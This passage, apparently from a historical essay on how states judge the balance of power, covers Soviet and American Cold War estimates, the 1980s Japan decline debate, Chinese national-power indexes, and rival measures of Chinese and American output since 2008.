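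Most of the world's largest and most advanced economies belonged to the American alliance, so any relative power the Soviet Union lost went mainly to its opponents. When Britain's share of world power fell, the gains went to several states that were also competing with one another, and British ministers could take some comfort from that. Britain had improved its position through agreements with Japan, France and Russia. As Wohlforth points out, a declining Soviet Union could hardly expect to win America's allies away from such a powerful patron.

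Brooks and Wohlforth add that the Soviet Union was a challenger that had never come close to first place. A leading state can decline for a long time and remain the leader, as the United States did while Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War. A challenger with little more than half its rival's output has to keep gaining or eventually give up the challenge. This may explain why Soviet leaders were so alarmed by a gap in growth rates that British ministers could argue about for years.

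The KGB built a computer model called VRYAN to measure the correlation of forces between the Soviet Union and the United States, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model was also meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so low that a pre-emptive attack might be necessary. According to Business Insider's account of the report, *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, and over 200 KGB employees did nothing but enter new data.

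The VRYAN model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A score of at least 60 meant that the Soviet Union was strong enough to deter an American first strike, and 70 was a desirable margin. A score below 40 meant that it was dangerously inferior. Business Insider reports that Soviet leaders depended heavily on the model during the war scare of the early 1980s. VRYAN was an almost pure example of the calculative model of assessment, although people still had to choose its 40,000 weights. To build a similar model in 1904, the British would first have had to decide whose fleet to count, a question that Selborne and Churchill kept reopening.

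Moscow had one main rival, but China had also become an enemy, and Soviet planners had to prepare for a war on that border as well. Soviet leaders also still had to decide which kind of power to compare. Their main rival was the same in 1970 and 1980, but around 1970 they looked at missiles and saw themselves rising.

Because the Soviet Union had one main rival, evidence of American decline also counted as good news. In the 1980s, many American writers and politicians believed that the United States was losing its place in the world. Kramer reports that Soviet officials followed that debate closely and took comfort from it.

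## American fears of a Soviet and a Japanese lead, 1976 to 1991

While Politburo members worried in private about Soviet weakness, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. By the late 1980s that fear had faded, and many feared Japan would pull ahead instead. Neither country overtook the United States. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up and Japan's long boom ended.

### The Soviet lead in missiles

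In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts write a rival to the agency's annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The panel, known as Team B and led by Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority. That year former officials and academics founded the Committee on the Present Danger to campaign for rearmament. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) quotes one founder, Eugene Rostow, as writing, "It takes Pearl Harbor to wake us up." Ronald Reagan belonged to the committee, and as president he told reporters in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had, on balance, a definite margin of superiority.

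The table shows the counts that the two governments exchanged in June 1979 for SALT II, an arms control treaty that the Senate never ratified. The last row gives the Pentagon's rough figures for the start of 1980.

| Long-range nuclear forces | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
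| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Warheads and bombs | about 9,000 | about 6,000 |

The Soviet Union had 638 more missile launchers, but the United States had many more bombers. The United States also had about 50 percent more warheads, because it had started putting several warheads on one missile earlier than the Soviet Union had.

Those who feared a Soviet lead concentrated on land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. It had 308 launchers for its largest missile, the SS-18, and each missile could carry ten warheads, for a total of 3,080. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would take 2,108. In theory, the SS-18s alone could destroy every American land-based missile and leave most of the Soviet force in reserve. Reagan's supporters called the years ahead a "window of vulnerability".

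This calculation assumed very accurate and reliable Soviet missiles. It also covered only about a quarter of American warheads. Submarines carried roughly half, and more than half of the submarines were at sea at any time, where the Soviet navy could not reliably find them. In 1982 General John Vessey, soon to be chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that he would not trade his forces for those of his Soviet counterpart. In 1983 a commission that Reagan had appointed, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, advised against judging the silos separately from the submarines and bombers.

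Team B had a reasonable complaint about method. According to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its work on the Soviet Union, analysts spent virtually all their effort estimating Soviet capabilities, and they assumed Soviet intentions more often than they argued for them. But the panel did worse on predictions that later counts could test. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that.

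Many American specialists also held views of Soviet aims that made them hard to reassure. Trachtenberg's 2014 paper describes a 1975 meeting of veteran diplomats and scholars in Miami, one of whom, Loy Henderson, thought that Moscow's main purpose was to become the most powerful country in the world and that in a few years it would no longer shrink from a confrontation. The political scientist Adam Ulam argued in 1978 that a regime whose doctrine had lost its appeal at home would try to prove its vitality by expanding abroad. Pipes took a similar view in 1984. If Ulam and Pipes were right, Americans could take no comfort from signs of Soviet decay, because a failing regime would be as aggressive as a successful one.

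### The cost of Soviet forces

To assess the armed forces as a whole, officials relied on the CIA's estimate of the dollar cost of Soviet forces. Analysts listed Soviet soldiers, tanks and ships and priced each at what the United States would have paid. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, called the estimate "the best, single aggregated measure" of the two countries' efforts in 1977, according to *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history by Noren, a former agency economist. On this basis, Soviet defence and space programmes in the 1970s were 36 per cent larger than American ones.

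Estimating Soviet military spending in dollars made it look larger relative to American spending. The Soviet Union had a great many conscripts and paid them very little, but a dollar estimate counted each of them at the wage of an American volunteer. Suppose one country has 4 million soldiers and buys 1,000 aircraft a year, while another has 2 million soldiers and buys 3,000 aircraft. If a soldier costs $10,000 and an aircraft $10 million, each country spends $50 billion. If a soldier costs 1,000 roubles and an aircraft 10 million, the first country spends 14 billion roubles, less than half of the second's 32 billion.

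The CIA lacked Soviet prices for American weapons, so it could make only a rough comparison in roubles, which put the Soviet lead at 29 per cent. Later work for 1973 to 1987 gave a Soviet lead of 21 per cent in dollars and only 7 per cent in roubles. The usual comparison also left out both countries' allies. By the CIA's figures, America and its allies produced about three times as much as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, in 1960, 1970 and 1980.

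In May 1976 the CIA announced that the Soviet Union had spent 55 to 60 billion roubles on defence in 1975. A year earlier it had put the figure at 34 billion. Its estimate of the defence share of Soviet output rose from less than 8 per cent to between 11 and 13. Noren reports that the revision caused consternation in the administration and in Congress. About nine tenths of the increase came from better information about prices, and hardly any from the discovery of new weapons. Soviet forces were as large as analysts had thought, but they cost more to produce. An American planner could have taken this as mildly good news, since it meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than he had believed and that defence was a heavier burden on the economy.

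The CIA made a more serious mistake about the trend in Soviet defence spending. Spending on new weapons stopped growing in about 1975, but until 1982 the agency kept reporting that total defence spending was rising by 4 or 5 per cent a year. Its analysts expected the weapons then under development to require ever larger budgets. In April 1981 a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s. The CIA corrected its estimates in 1983, despite resistance from its own senior officials and the Pentagon.

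The recognition lag was therefore seven or eight years. Over seven years, growth of 4.5 per cent a year raises spending by 36 per cent, while growth of 2 per cent, close to the revised rate, raises it by 15 per cent. By the time the new estimate appeared, Congress had approved the first two years of Reagan's military build-up.

### The CIA and the Soviet economy

After the Soviet collapse, critics also attacked the CIA for its economic estimates. The most prominent was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator and former academic who wanted to abolish the agency. He wrote in 1991 that for thirty years it had misled presidents about the size and growth of the Soviet economy. He said it had described a country that was growing faster than the United States and would one day surpass it, and that the economy had been thought three times as large as it turned out to be. Trachtenberg (2018),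 in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, rejects nearly all of this. The economist Abraham Becker had also defended the agency, in *Intelligence Fiasco or Reasoned Accounting?* (1994).

Moynihan's charge about growth fits the late 1950s. Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, warned in 1959 that the gap between the American and Soviet economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 per cent a year. In the first presidential debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 per cent of America's and said he did not want it to reach 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent.

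In January 1964 the CIA told the press that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in each of the previous two years, and President Lyndon Johnson sent officials to Europe to brief the NATO allies. By 1966 the agency's leading specialist, Rush Greenslade, called the slowdown "a well-known story". Later CIA estimates showed Soviet output rising from 48 per cent of American output in 1961 to 51 per cent in 1969, and then falling from 58 per cent in 1975 to 55 per cent in 1983. This information was public, and CIA analysts published more than 80 papers on the Soviet economy through a committee of Congress between 1962 and 1987.

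The specialists also came to understand why growth was slowing. The CIA used a standard equation, for which Noren gives these illustrative weights:

growth of output ≈ 0.75 × growth of labour + 0.25 × growth of capital + growth of productivity

Suppose the workforce grows at 1 per cent a year, the capital stock (machines and buildings) at 8 per cent, and productivity not at all. Output then grows by 0.75 + 2, or 2.75 per cent. If the state keeps investing the same share of its output, investment also grows at 2.75 per cent, and in time the capital stock will grow no faster than that. Output growth then drops to about 1.4 per cent, which slows investment again, and the economy ends up growing at 1 per cent, the same rate as the workforce.

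The Harvard economist Abram Bergson had been cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961. Over the following years he concluded that the state could keep growth up for a while by investing a larger share of output, but only at the expense of consumers, and that the slowdown would get worse without higher productivity. In the early 1960s American officials had mostly blamed the slowdown on high military spending, which Moscow could have cut, whereas Bergson's explanation implied that the problem would last.

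Moynihan's charge about the size of the Soviet economy has more merit, though far less than he claimed. The CIA had to convert roubles into dollars, and for 1955 it found that Soviet output was 53 per cent of American output at dollar prices but only 27 per cent at rouble prices. Each country made more of the things that were cheap at home, so its relative output was higher at the other's prices. The agency usually quoted the geometric mean of the two ratios, here 38 per cent, and it told readers of its later studies that such ratios were upper bounds because it had not fully allowed for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

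The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that Soviet output peaked in about 1975 at 45 per cent of America's. The CIA's figure then was 58 per cent, about 29 per cent too high by Maddison's estimate. If the CIA's figure had been three times too high, Soviet output would have been less than a fifth of America's, and Trachtenberg argues that a country so poor could never have built the Soviet armed forces. Overestimating output by the same proportion every year would also have left the CIA's estimate of Soviet growth correct.

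The CIA was much worse at predicting the consequences of the Soviet slowdown. In July 1984 it thought economic trouble was unlikely, by 1990, to cause widespread unrest or bring in leaders with significantly different foreign policy aims. Gorbachev took office eight months later. The CIA could also be too pessimistic about the Soviet economy. In 1977 it predicted that oil production would peak by the early 1980s at no more than 600 million tons a year and then fall sharply, but production was 616 million tons in 1983 and 624 million in 1988.

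Trachtenberg shows that the information was available, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Reagan, at least, had taken it in. In June 1982, ten weeks after he spoke of a Soviet margin of superiority, he told the British Parliament that Soviet growth had been declining since the 1950s and that the system was in crisis. He evidently saw no contradiction, since the March remark was about weapons and the June speech was about the economy. Richard Helms, an earlier CIA director, had connected the two subjects in 1971, when he told Congress that the Soviet economy was now so large that even slow growth meant a substantial increase in output. Economic problems would therefore not force Moscow to give up particular weapons, he said. His reasoning was sensible for a single year's budget but would not hold over twenty years.

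### Japan and the decline debate

Japan's strength was in manufacturing for export. It overtook the United States in car production in 1980, and in 1987 Americans bought $56 billion more in goods from Japan than they sold there, more than a third of the total US trade deficit. In 1978 Robert Noyce, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, said of the Japanese that "they are out to slit our throats". Ten years later Japanese firms sold about half of the world's semiconductors and American firms about 37 per cent, a reversal of their positions in 1978. Japan's lead was greatest in memory chips.

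Many Americans treated chips as a national security issue because modern weapons depended on them. The Pentagon began paying half the costs of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, by the early 1990s the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington was warning of "semiconductor vulnerability", whereas Americans had earlier feared "missile vulnerability".

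Paul Kennedy supplied the historical argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, which became a best-seller in 1988. He argued that uneven growth slowly moves wealth from one state to another. A leading power takes on commitments abroad when its share of the world's wealth is at its height, and the commitments remain after that share falls. To meet them, it spends more on its armed forces than its competitors do, which leaves less for investment and makes it fall behind faster. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch". He wrote that American obligations were "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously". Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) reports that he compared the United States with Edwardian Britain. In the mid-1980s the United States spent about 6 per cent of its output on defence, and Japan about 1 per cent.

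The argument annoyed the Reagan administration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Upset by Book Saying U.S. Is Courting Decline*, Assistant Secretary of State Gaston Sigur told an audience in Tokyo that American policy was "responsible outreach". The book mattered in Washington because it helped those who wanted Japan and other allies to pay more for their own defence.

Joseph Nye, also at Harvard, disputed the figures. His *Soft Power* points out that the American share of world output had averaged 23 per cent since the mid-1970s. CIA figures that allowed for differences in prices showed a slight rise, from 25 per cent in 1975 to 26 per cent in 1988. The share had fallen before the mid-1970s, but from a peak that was artificially high because the Second World War had ruined America's competitors. Their recovery accounted for most of the fall and was over by then.

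Kennedy and Nye continued the argument in The New York Review of Books, where Kennedy objected to Nye's use of 1938 as the normal prewar year, and Nye replied that Kennedy's own figures, from Bairoch, covered only industry. By Bairoch's estimates, the American share of world manufacturing was 39 per cent in 1928, 31 per cent in 1938, 45 per cent in 1953 and just under 32 per cent in 1980. The choice of starting year therefore matters a great deal, since the share fell 13 points between 1953 and 1980 but shows no loss if 1938 is the starting point. Kennedy had reason to complain, because the United States was in a deep recession in 1938. But 1953 is no better as a starting point, and neither year helps much in judging the 1980s, when the American share of total output was steady on Nye's figures.

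Nye also rejected the comparison with Britain. Edwardian Britain faced a single rival, Germany, in both industry and arms. As he told American Heritage, America's military rival was in severe decline, while its economic competitors were allies without large armed forces. He thought giving up commitments abroad would speed up the loss of American influence. In the Los Angeles Times (1988), he named the country's openness to foreign talent as a strength that neither the Soviet Union nor Japan shared.

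Huntington at first sided with Nye. In a 1988 essay he counted four earlier waves of pessimism since the Second World War, the first following the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. He said Japanese growth already showed diminishing returns and the real American weakness was household overspending. "Consumerism not militarism is the threat to American strength," he wrote. Americans were consuming 78 per cent of national output, compared with 67 per cent for the Japanese. He also thought the pessimists were useful, because a public that periodically feared decline would support the measures needed to prevent it.

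This last claim is hard to test, since any alarm followed by a recovery seems to confirm it. Huntington did not stay reassured for long, and in articles from 1991 and 1993 he described Japan as a serious threat to America's economic position. By 1993 the Tokyo stock market had lost more than half its value.

### The two economies after 1991

The table, based on World Bank figures, compares the total output of Japan and the United States at market exchange rates.

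| Year | Yen per dollar | Japanese output as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 239 | 33% |
| 1988 | 128 | 59% |
| 1991 | 135 | 59% |
| 1995 | 94 | 73% |
| 2000 | 108 | 48% |
| 2010 | 88 | 38% |
| 2024 | 151 | 14% |

Nearly all of Japan's apparent gain on the United States between 1985 and 1988 came from the currency. Measured in dollars, Japan's economy grew from 33 to 59 per cent of the size of America's in those three years, a rate that would have brought it level within another five. The yen's value in dollars rose by 86 per cent over the same period, which would have raised the ratio from 33 to 61 per cent even if neither economy had changed in size. The weak yen of 2024 likewise exaggerates Japan's later fall relative to the United States.

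Maddison's figures, which remove the effect of exchange rates, show a much smaller change. Japanese output rose from 37 per cent of American output in 1980 to 40 per cent in 1990. At that rate, Japan would have needed more than a century to catch up. Instead the ratio fell from 41 per cent in 1991 to 31 per cent in 2008.

Those figures also cast doubt on Huntington's idea that fear of decline led to renewal, which has held up less well than his remark about diminishing returns. American growth did not speed up. It averaged about 3.2 per cent a year in the 1980s and 2.9 per cent a year from 1991 to 2008. The whole reversal came from the fall in Japanese growth, from about 4 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The main causes of that fall were in Japan, where share and land prices collapsed and left the banks with bad loans.

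The evidence for his theory is stronger in semiconductors. American firms regained the lead in 1993, and by 2019 they had about half of the world market, while the Japanese share had fallen to about 10 per cent. Sematech and a 1986 trade agreement with Japan may have helped. But Intel had abandoned memory chips for processors in 1985, before either measure existed, and the Japanese firms later lost much of the memory business to South Korea. Counts of market share in the 1980s were accurate, but they gave most weight to memory chips, which were about to become less profitable.

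In the New Statesman (2023), Kennedy conceded that his book "may well have missed its moment" if it had come out three years later. He never predicted that Japan would replace the United States, and his general point about uneven growth does not depend on Japan. Time's review, *Why All Empires Come to Dust*, noted that he also expected China to gain and considered the Soviet economy stagnant. His case was weakest where he treated a recovery from the war as the start of a long decline.

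In both alarms, Americans judged a rival's overall power by its strongest field, which was land-based missiles for the Soviet Union and exports and memory chips for Japan. They also assumed that a recent rise would continue, although Soviet arms purchases had been flat for years and Japan's apparent surge was mostly a change in the exchange rate. Americans overestimated both rivals, whereas the formula of Tessman and colleagues, in which leaders hardly register a rival's gains, predicts that they would underestimate them. Some Americans had a motive to overestimate. Higher estimates of Soviet strength helped the Pentagon's budget, and chipmakers who warned about Japan were asking for government help.

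Yet a run of false alarms is weak evidence that the next one will be false. The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009) made this point when Americans were again debating decline. Kennedy notes, in a longer version of his essay on the website Bunk, that Japan had only half as many people as the United States in 1988. To match American output, each Japanese person would have had to produce twice as much as each American. A rival with a much larger population would not face that limit.

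## How China and the United States have judged their balance since 2008

Chinese scholars have spent forty years trying to express national power as a single number, but they have ranked their own country both second and seventh in the world for the same year. Chinese leaders' public language about American power changed most after a financial crash and an American election. Both facts count against the calculative model, which ought to fit China better than it fitted Edwardian Britain, given this long effort at measurement and the size of China's population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output if each of its citizens produced a quarter as much as an American.

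### Comprehensive national power

The Chinese term for a country's total strength is "comprehensive national power" (*zonghe guoli*). Quam's *PRC Conceptions of Comprehensive National Power* (2025) cites a Chinese definition of it as the resources a state has for its survival and development, together with its ability to use them for strategic ends. Work on measuring it began in 1984, as part of a study of China's defence needs for the year 2000. Michael Pillsbury's *Geopolitical Power Calculations* describes how Colonel Huang Shuofeng, a military scholar, first looked at foreign formulas and rejected Ray Cline's because it left out science and technology and could not show how power changed over time.

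In 1996 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published an index with 64 indicators in eight groups. On most indicators the leading country received 100 and the others received proportionally lower scores. CASS then weighted the groups so that a country that led on every indicator would score 100 overall. The table gives the weights and the scores for 1990.

| Component | Weight | United States | China |
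|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | 8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Domestic economy | 28 | 24.3 | 7.5 |
| Foreign trade and reserves | 13 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| Science and technology | 15 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Social development | 10 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Military | 10 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Government control | 8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Foreign affairs | 8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.1 | 32.3 |

Some of these figures are based on opinion. A questionnaire answered by 59 specialists supplied 60 percent of the score for government. The weights also depended on judgement, and the researchers evidently had a rough idea of how countries should rank before they calculated the order. Without the weights, countries with large resources and few people did very well, and Canada apparently ranked third in the world. The researchers thought this did not match Canada's real importance, and in the weighted version it came eighth.

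Huang used an equation instead:

power = K × Hᵃ × Sᵇ

H stands for hard resources such as industry and weapons, S for soft ones such as politics and education, and K for how well the leadership coordinates them. The exponents a and b depend on whether a country is developed and whether it is at peace. Because K multiplies everything else, lowering a country's leadership score by a fifth also lowers its estimated total power by a fifth.

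Pillsbury extended the Huang and CASS forecasts to 2020. Huang put China's score at 54 per cent of the American score in 2000, and had China's growing at 5.8 per cent a year and the American one at 2.7 per cent. At those rates China would reach 97 per cent of the American score by 2020. On the CASS figures it would reach only 61 per cent and rank seventh, while Japan would rank first. CASS had assumed that Japan's boom would continue, as many Americans did in the 1980s. Huang's forecast for China looks more accurate today, but he also expected the Soviet Union to be the second most powerful country in 2000.

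Later rankings were no more consistent. Two Chinese scholars, Li Shenming and Wang Yizhou, ranked China sixth in 2006 and seventh in 2010. They also moved Japan from seventh to second between those years, which no real change in Japan could explain. Yet in the yearbook he edited, the economist Hu Angang ranked China second from 2005 onwards.

Hu later claimed that China had overtaken the United States in 2013. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, he added up each country's share of the world total in eight kinds of resources, weighting economic and technological resources at 0.2 each and the other six at 0.1 each. By this measure, China had 16.57 per cent of world power and the United States had 16.32 per cent.

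The result depends heavily on human resources, which Hu measured by multiplying the working-age population by its average years of schooling. China had 25.2 per cent of the world total and the United States 7.6. Without that component, China's score falls by 2.5 points and America's by 0.8, and the United States leads by about 10 per cent. In 1996 another Chinese scholar, Yan Xuetong, had treated China's population as a handicap. He thought 200 million people was ideal for a great power and rated China's manpower at 0.3 times America's, whereas Hu's figures put it at 3.3 times.

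China's National Bureau of Statistics began its own project on comprehensive national power in 2013 but has never published a formula. Officials still report that China's power has "leaped to a new stage", so Quam (2026), in *CNP Part IV*, infers that somebody is still calculating it. However, the Center for Strategic Translation's *Predicting the Future* notes that most Chinese who use the term "comprehensive national power" do no calculation. Quam concedes that it is hard to tell whether officials consult the scores or use the phrase to justify requests for money. He adds that any honest index must score political leadership, and that a Chinese statistician could hardly give it a low score.

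### 2008 as an occasion for reassessment

Rush Doshi, an American scholar who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues in *The Long Game* that China changes its strategy when its leaders revise their view of American strength. He cites what they say at major party meetings, especially about the "international balance of forces", which he reads as a polite name for the balance between China and the United States. In the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, Deng and his successor Jiang Zemin told officials to hide China's capabilities and bide their time.

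Doshi dates the next reassessment to the 2008 financial crisis. At a conference of Chinese ambassadors in 2009, President Hu Jintao spoke of "a major change in the balance of international forces", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. He also revised Deng's guidance to stress "actively accomplishing something". That year Yuan Peng, an analyst at a research institute under the Ministry of State Security, wrote that America's troubles were producing "great changes unseen in a century".

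The phrase then almost disappeared, because Chinese commentators still expected the United States to remain the only superpower. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, an excerpt from the book (Doshi, 2021), describes its return in 2017, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union and the United States had elected Donald Trump. The senior diplomat Yang Jiechi used a version of the phrase a week before Trump's inauguration, and Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, adopted it in a speech to ambassadors that December. Xi also called the trend towards a more even balance irreversible. After the pandemic reached the West in 2020, Chinese scholars wrote more openly that "the East rises and the West falls".

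Unlike the Boer War, which had not altered Britain's share of world industry, the crisis of 2008 came with a large shift in relative output. China's output at market exchange rates rose from about a quarter of America's in 2007 to two fifths by 2010, so leaders who only read the statistics would also have revised their estimates. But the ratio hardly changed between 2015 and 2017, so if Chinese leaders revised their view in 2017, it was because of what they thought Brexit and Trump revealed about Western politics.

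Quam, in *CNP Part III*, agrees with Doshi about the first occasion but gives more importance to China's rank. Around 2010, Chinese analysts were concluding that China had become the world's second power, and several argued that it should therefore act like one. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China cut off exports to Japan of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. This was two years before Xi took power, so his personality cannot explain it. But Quam relies partly on later claims. Hu Angang's statement that America entered "sustained decline" around 2005 comes from a 2017 article, so it does not show that anyone in Beijing believed this in 2005.

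### Slogans and private belief

Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China, examined the same kind of material in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* (China Leadership Monitor, 2021) and was much less sure what it showed. Many Chinese writers use "great changes" to cover new technology, globalization and climate change as well as the balance of power. The slogan about East and West appeared in the People's Daily in 2012, and for some years writers used it mainly for the economic growth of developing countries. A Chinese scholar whom Shi interviewed said that the slogan neither predicts nor celebrates American decline.

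Swaine also found senior officials who denied American decline outright. In July 2021 the vice foreign minister, Le Yucheng, said that American strength would be "insurmountable for a long time to come". But diplomats have reasons to reassure foreigners, just as party leaders have reasons to encourage their followers, so the denials are no better evidence of belief than the slogans.

In 2021 Swaine could find no text in which Xi himself clearly used the phrase about East and West. But in early 2023 Xi told new members of the party's Central Committee that there was a stark contrast between "the rise of the East and decline of the West". The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech in January 2025. In *Occidental Fall*, a 2026 study, Czin and Matthias call it the most authoritative statement on record that the leadership thinks the West is declining. The speech weakens Swaine's case, though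 Xi was also trying to motivate the officials he was addressing.

The speech came just after China had abandoned its strict Covid controls in some disorder, while the American economy was growing strongly. Czin and Matthias find that Chinese commentators treat nearly everything as a sign of American decline. These commentators say the United States is clinging to its dominance when it confronts China, and that it can no longer lead when it withdraws from international bodies. Party writers start from the conclusion that America is declining because Lenin taught that capitalism would decay. No American action could contradict this view, so it is a fixed image of the kind the perceptual model describes, but people may repeat it without relying on it when they make decisions.

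China's policy might be a better guide to its leaders' beliefs than their speeches, but neither bold nor cautious behaviour can settle what they believe. Some American analysts predicted in 2021 that confidence in US decline would make China more aggressive. Czin and Matthias think that for several years it did not, and that Chinese policy towards the United States was mostly reactive. Yet one would also expect restraint from leaders who think time is on their side. German officials before 1914 recommended patience towards Britain for the same reason.

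The Soviet case suggests further caution about inferring leaders' private beliefs from their public statements. Soviet leaders kept praising the correlation of forces in public after they had begun to worry in private, and historians learned this only when the archives opened. Cho and Le Corre, in *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power*, are uncertain whether Xi privately believes that American decline is permanent. They note that the United States has kept about 26 per cent of world output while China struggles with a property slump and an ageing population. Doshi has good evidence that the official line changed in 2009 and 2017, but only indirect evidence that private estimates changed at the same time.

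### Chinese assessments in 2025 and 2026

Chinese official language has become more confident since Trump returned to office in January 2025. That April, the institute where Yuan had worked announced that the world had moved from American hegemony to a "multipolar reality". In December the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* that a single power's dominance was becoming unsustainable, listing economic decline and social fragmentation among the symptoms. Czin and Matthias counted the standard phrases about Western decline in a database of Chinese publications. Use of these phrases in academic journals fell after 2021 but stayed well above the level before Trump's first election. In newspapers, it rose sharply in 2025.

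Chinese policy also became bolder. In October 2025, after a new American trade restriction, the government imposed broad export controls on rare earths, which Czin and Matthias read as a move from defence to offence. They also see confidence in the party's plan for the next five years, which refers to gaining the "strategic initiative", that they did not find in the previous plan.

Scholars are more divided. In July 2026 Zheng Yongnian warned Chinese readers not to assume that American decline would end in collapse, because the dollar and a lead in new technologies make the United States hard to replace (Chen 2026, *Don't assume US decline will lead to its fall, warns Chinese scholar*). Wang Jisi of Peking University holds that the United States is still declining but remains resilient. According to *American Power* (Wu 2026), Chinese strategists are again debating whether the decline is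 real and reversible. A few years ago Wu Xinbo wrote that the United States was "spiritually exhausted, physically weak".

Many Chinese analysts also think a declining America is dangerous because it may lash out. Americans have made the same argument about China. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in 2021 that China was near its peak, that its leaders knew it, and that they might therefore use force while they still could.

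### Three measures of output

American judgements of the balance depend heavily on how analysts compare the two economies. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's output, converted into dollars at market exchange rates, at $19.4 trillion for China and $30.6 trillion for the United States. By this measure, China's output was 63 per cent of America's.

A dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in America, because haircuts, housing and soldiers cost less there. Purchasing-power parity corrects for this by valuing both countries' goods and services at common prices. By this measure, Chinese output was $41.0 trillion, or 134 per cent of America's.

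Beckley objects that both figures measure size without subtracting the cost of feeding, policing and protecting a large population. His "net" measure multiplies output by output per head. With populations of 1,405 million and 342 million, and output at purchasing-power parity, the sum is:

- China: 41.0 × (41.0 ÷ 1,405) = 1.20
- United States: 30.6 × (30.6 ÷ 342) = 2.74

China therefore has 44 per cent of American net power. The table compares these results with those for 2015, using the IMF's estimates from October of that year.

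| China compared with the United States | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | 63% | 63% |
| Output at purchasing-power parity | 109% | 134% |
| Net measure, purchasing-power parity | 28% | 44% |
| Net measure, market exchange rates | 9% | 10% |

An analyst could therefore report that China has already overtaken the United States, that it is less than half as strong, or that it has gained nothing in ten years. The last conclusion is the weakest. At market exchange rates, the ratio of China's GDP to that of the United States rose to about 75 per cent in 2021 and then fell, although China's economy grew faster in real terms throughout. Over the next four years the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar, and American prices rose by about a sixth while Chinese prices hardly changed. Market exchange rates therefore hid part of China's rise, though they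 had exaggerated Japan's in the 1980s.

Market exchange rates show what a country can buy abroad, such as oil, foreign companies or influence through loans. Purchasing-power parity is a better guide to how many soldiers and ships a government can pay for at home, though it works less well for advanced equipment that must be imported.

The best argument for the net measure is historical. Angus Maddison estimated that China's output in 1870 was nearly twice Britain's, yet Britain had recently defeated China in two wars. Beckley's formula rates Britain as about three times as strong as China. Beckley also found that his measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than total output or CINC. CINC, which counts people and soldiers directly, puts China well ahead of the United States today.

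But the formula raises a country's score when it loses any small group whose output per head is less than half the national average. If China lost a province of 100 million people who each produced $10,000 a year, its output would fall by $1 trillion, but its net score would rise from 1.20 to 1.23 because output per head would go up. Poor provinces still supply taxes, recruits and workers, so the measure probably subtracts too much.

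It also makes it very hard for China to match the United States. With 4.1 times as many people, China would need about twice American output to be equal on the net measure (√4.1 ≈ 2.0). At the pace of the past ten years, its output at purchasing-power parity would take about another twenty years to reach that level, and Chinese growth has been slowing. By contrast, Quam raises the possibility that the Chinese indexes, with suitable weights, could rank China first in comprehensive national power even if it never passed the United States in total output.

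### Which economy people think is first

Since 2008, the American pollster Pew Research Center has asked people in many countries which economy leads the world. That year, respondents in most of the countries surveyed named the United States. By 2012, respondents in most of the 14 countries polled every year named China, while Chinese respondents still named the United States, according to Quartz's *China is the new economic superpower in the eyes of the world*.

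The newest survey with this question is Pew Research Center's *International Views of China Turn Slightly More Positive* (2025). The table compares its results with those from 2017, reported in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More Name U.S. Than China as World's Leading Economic Power*, and those from 2023, reported in Axios' *More see U.S. as top global economy over China in post-COVID reversal*. Each percentage is the median across the countries surveyed.

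| Year | Countries | Named the United States | Named China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 42% | 32% |
| 2023 | 23 | 41% | 33% |
| 2025 | 25 | 39% | 41% |

Pew did not poll the same countries each time, so small differences mean little, but opinion within single countries has swung widely. In Germany, the share naming the United States rose from 17 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent in 2023. Opinion has also diverged from the economic statistics. Between 2012 and 2017, China's output gained quickly at market exchange rates, yet more people came to name the United States. Since 2023, China has gained in the polls but not at market rates. People seem to respond more to news about crises, pandemics and presidents than to output.

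More recently, Pew asked how favourably people view the two countries. In 2026, people in 25 of 36 countries and territories viewed China more favourably than the United States (WRVO, 2026). This is a reversal, but a country can become less popular without becoming weaker.

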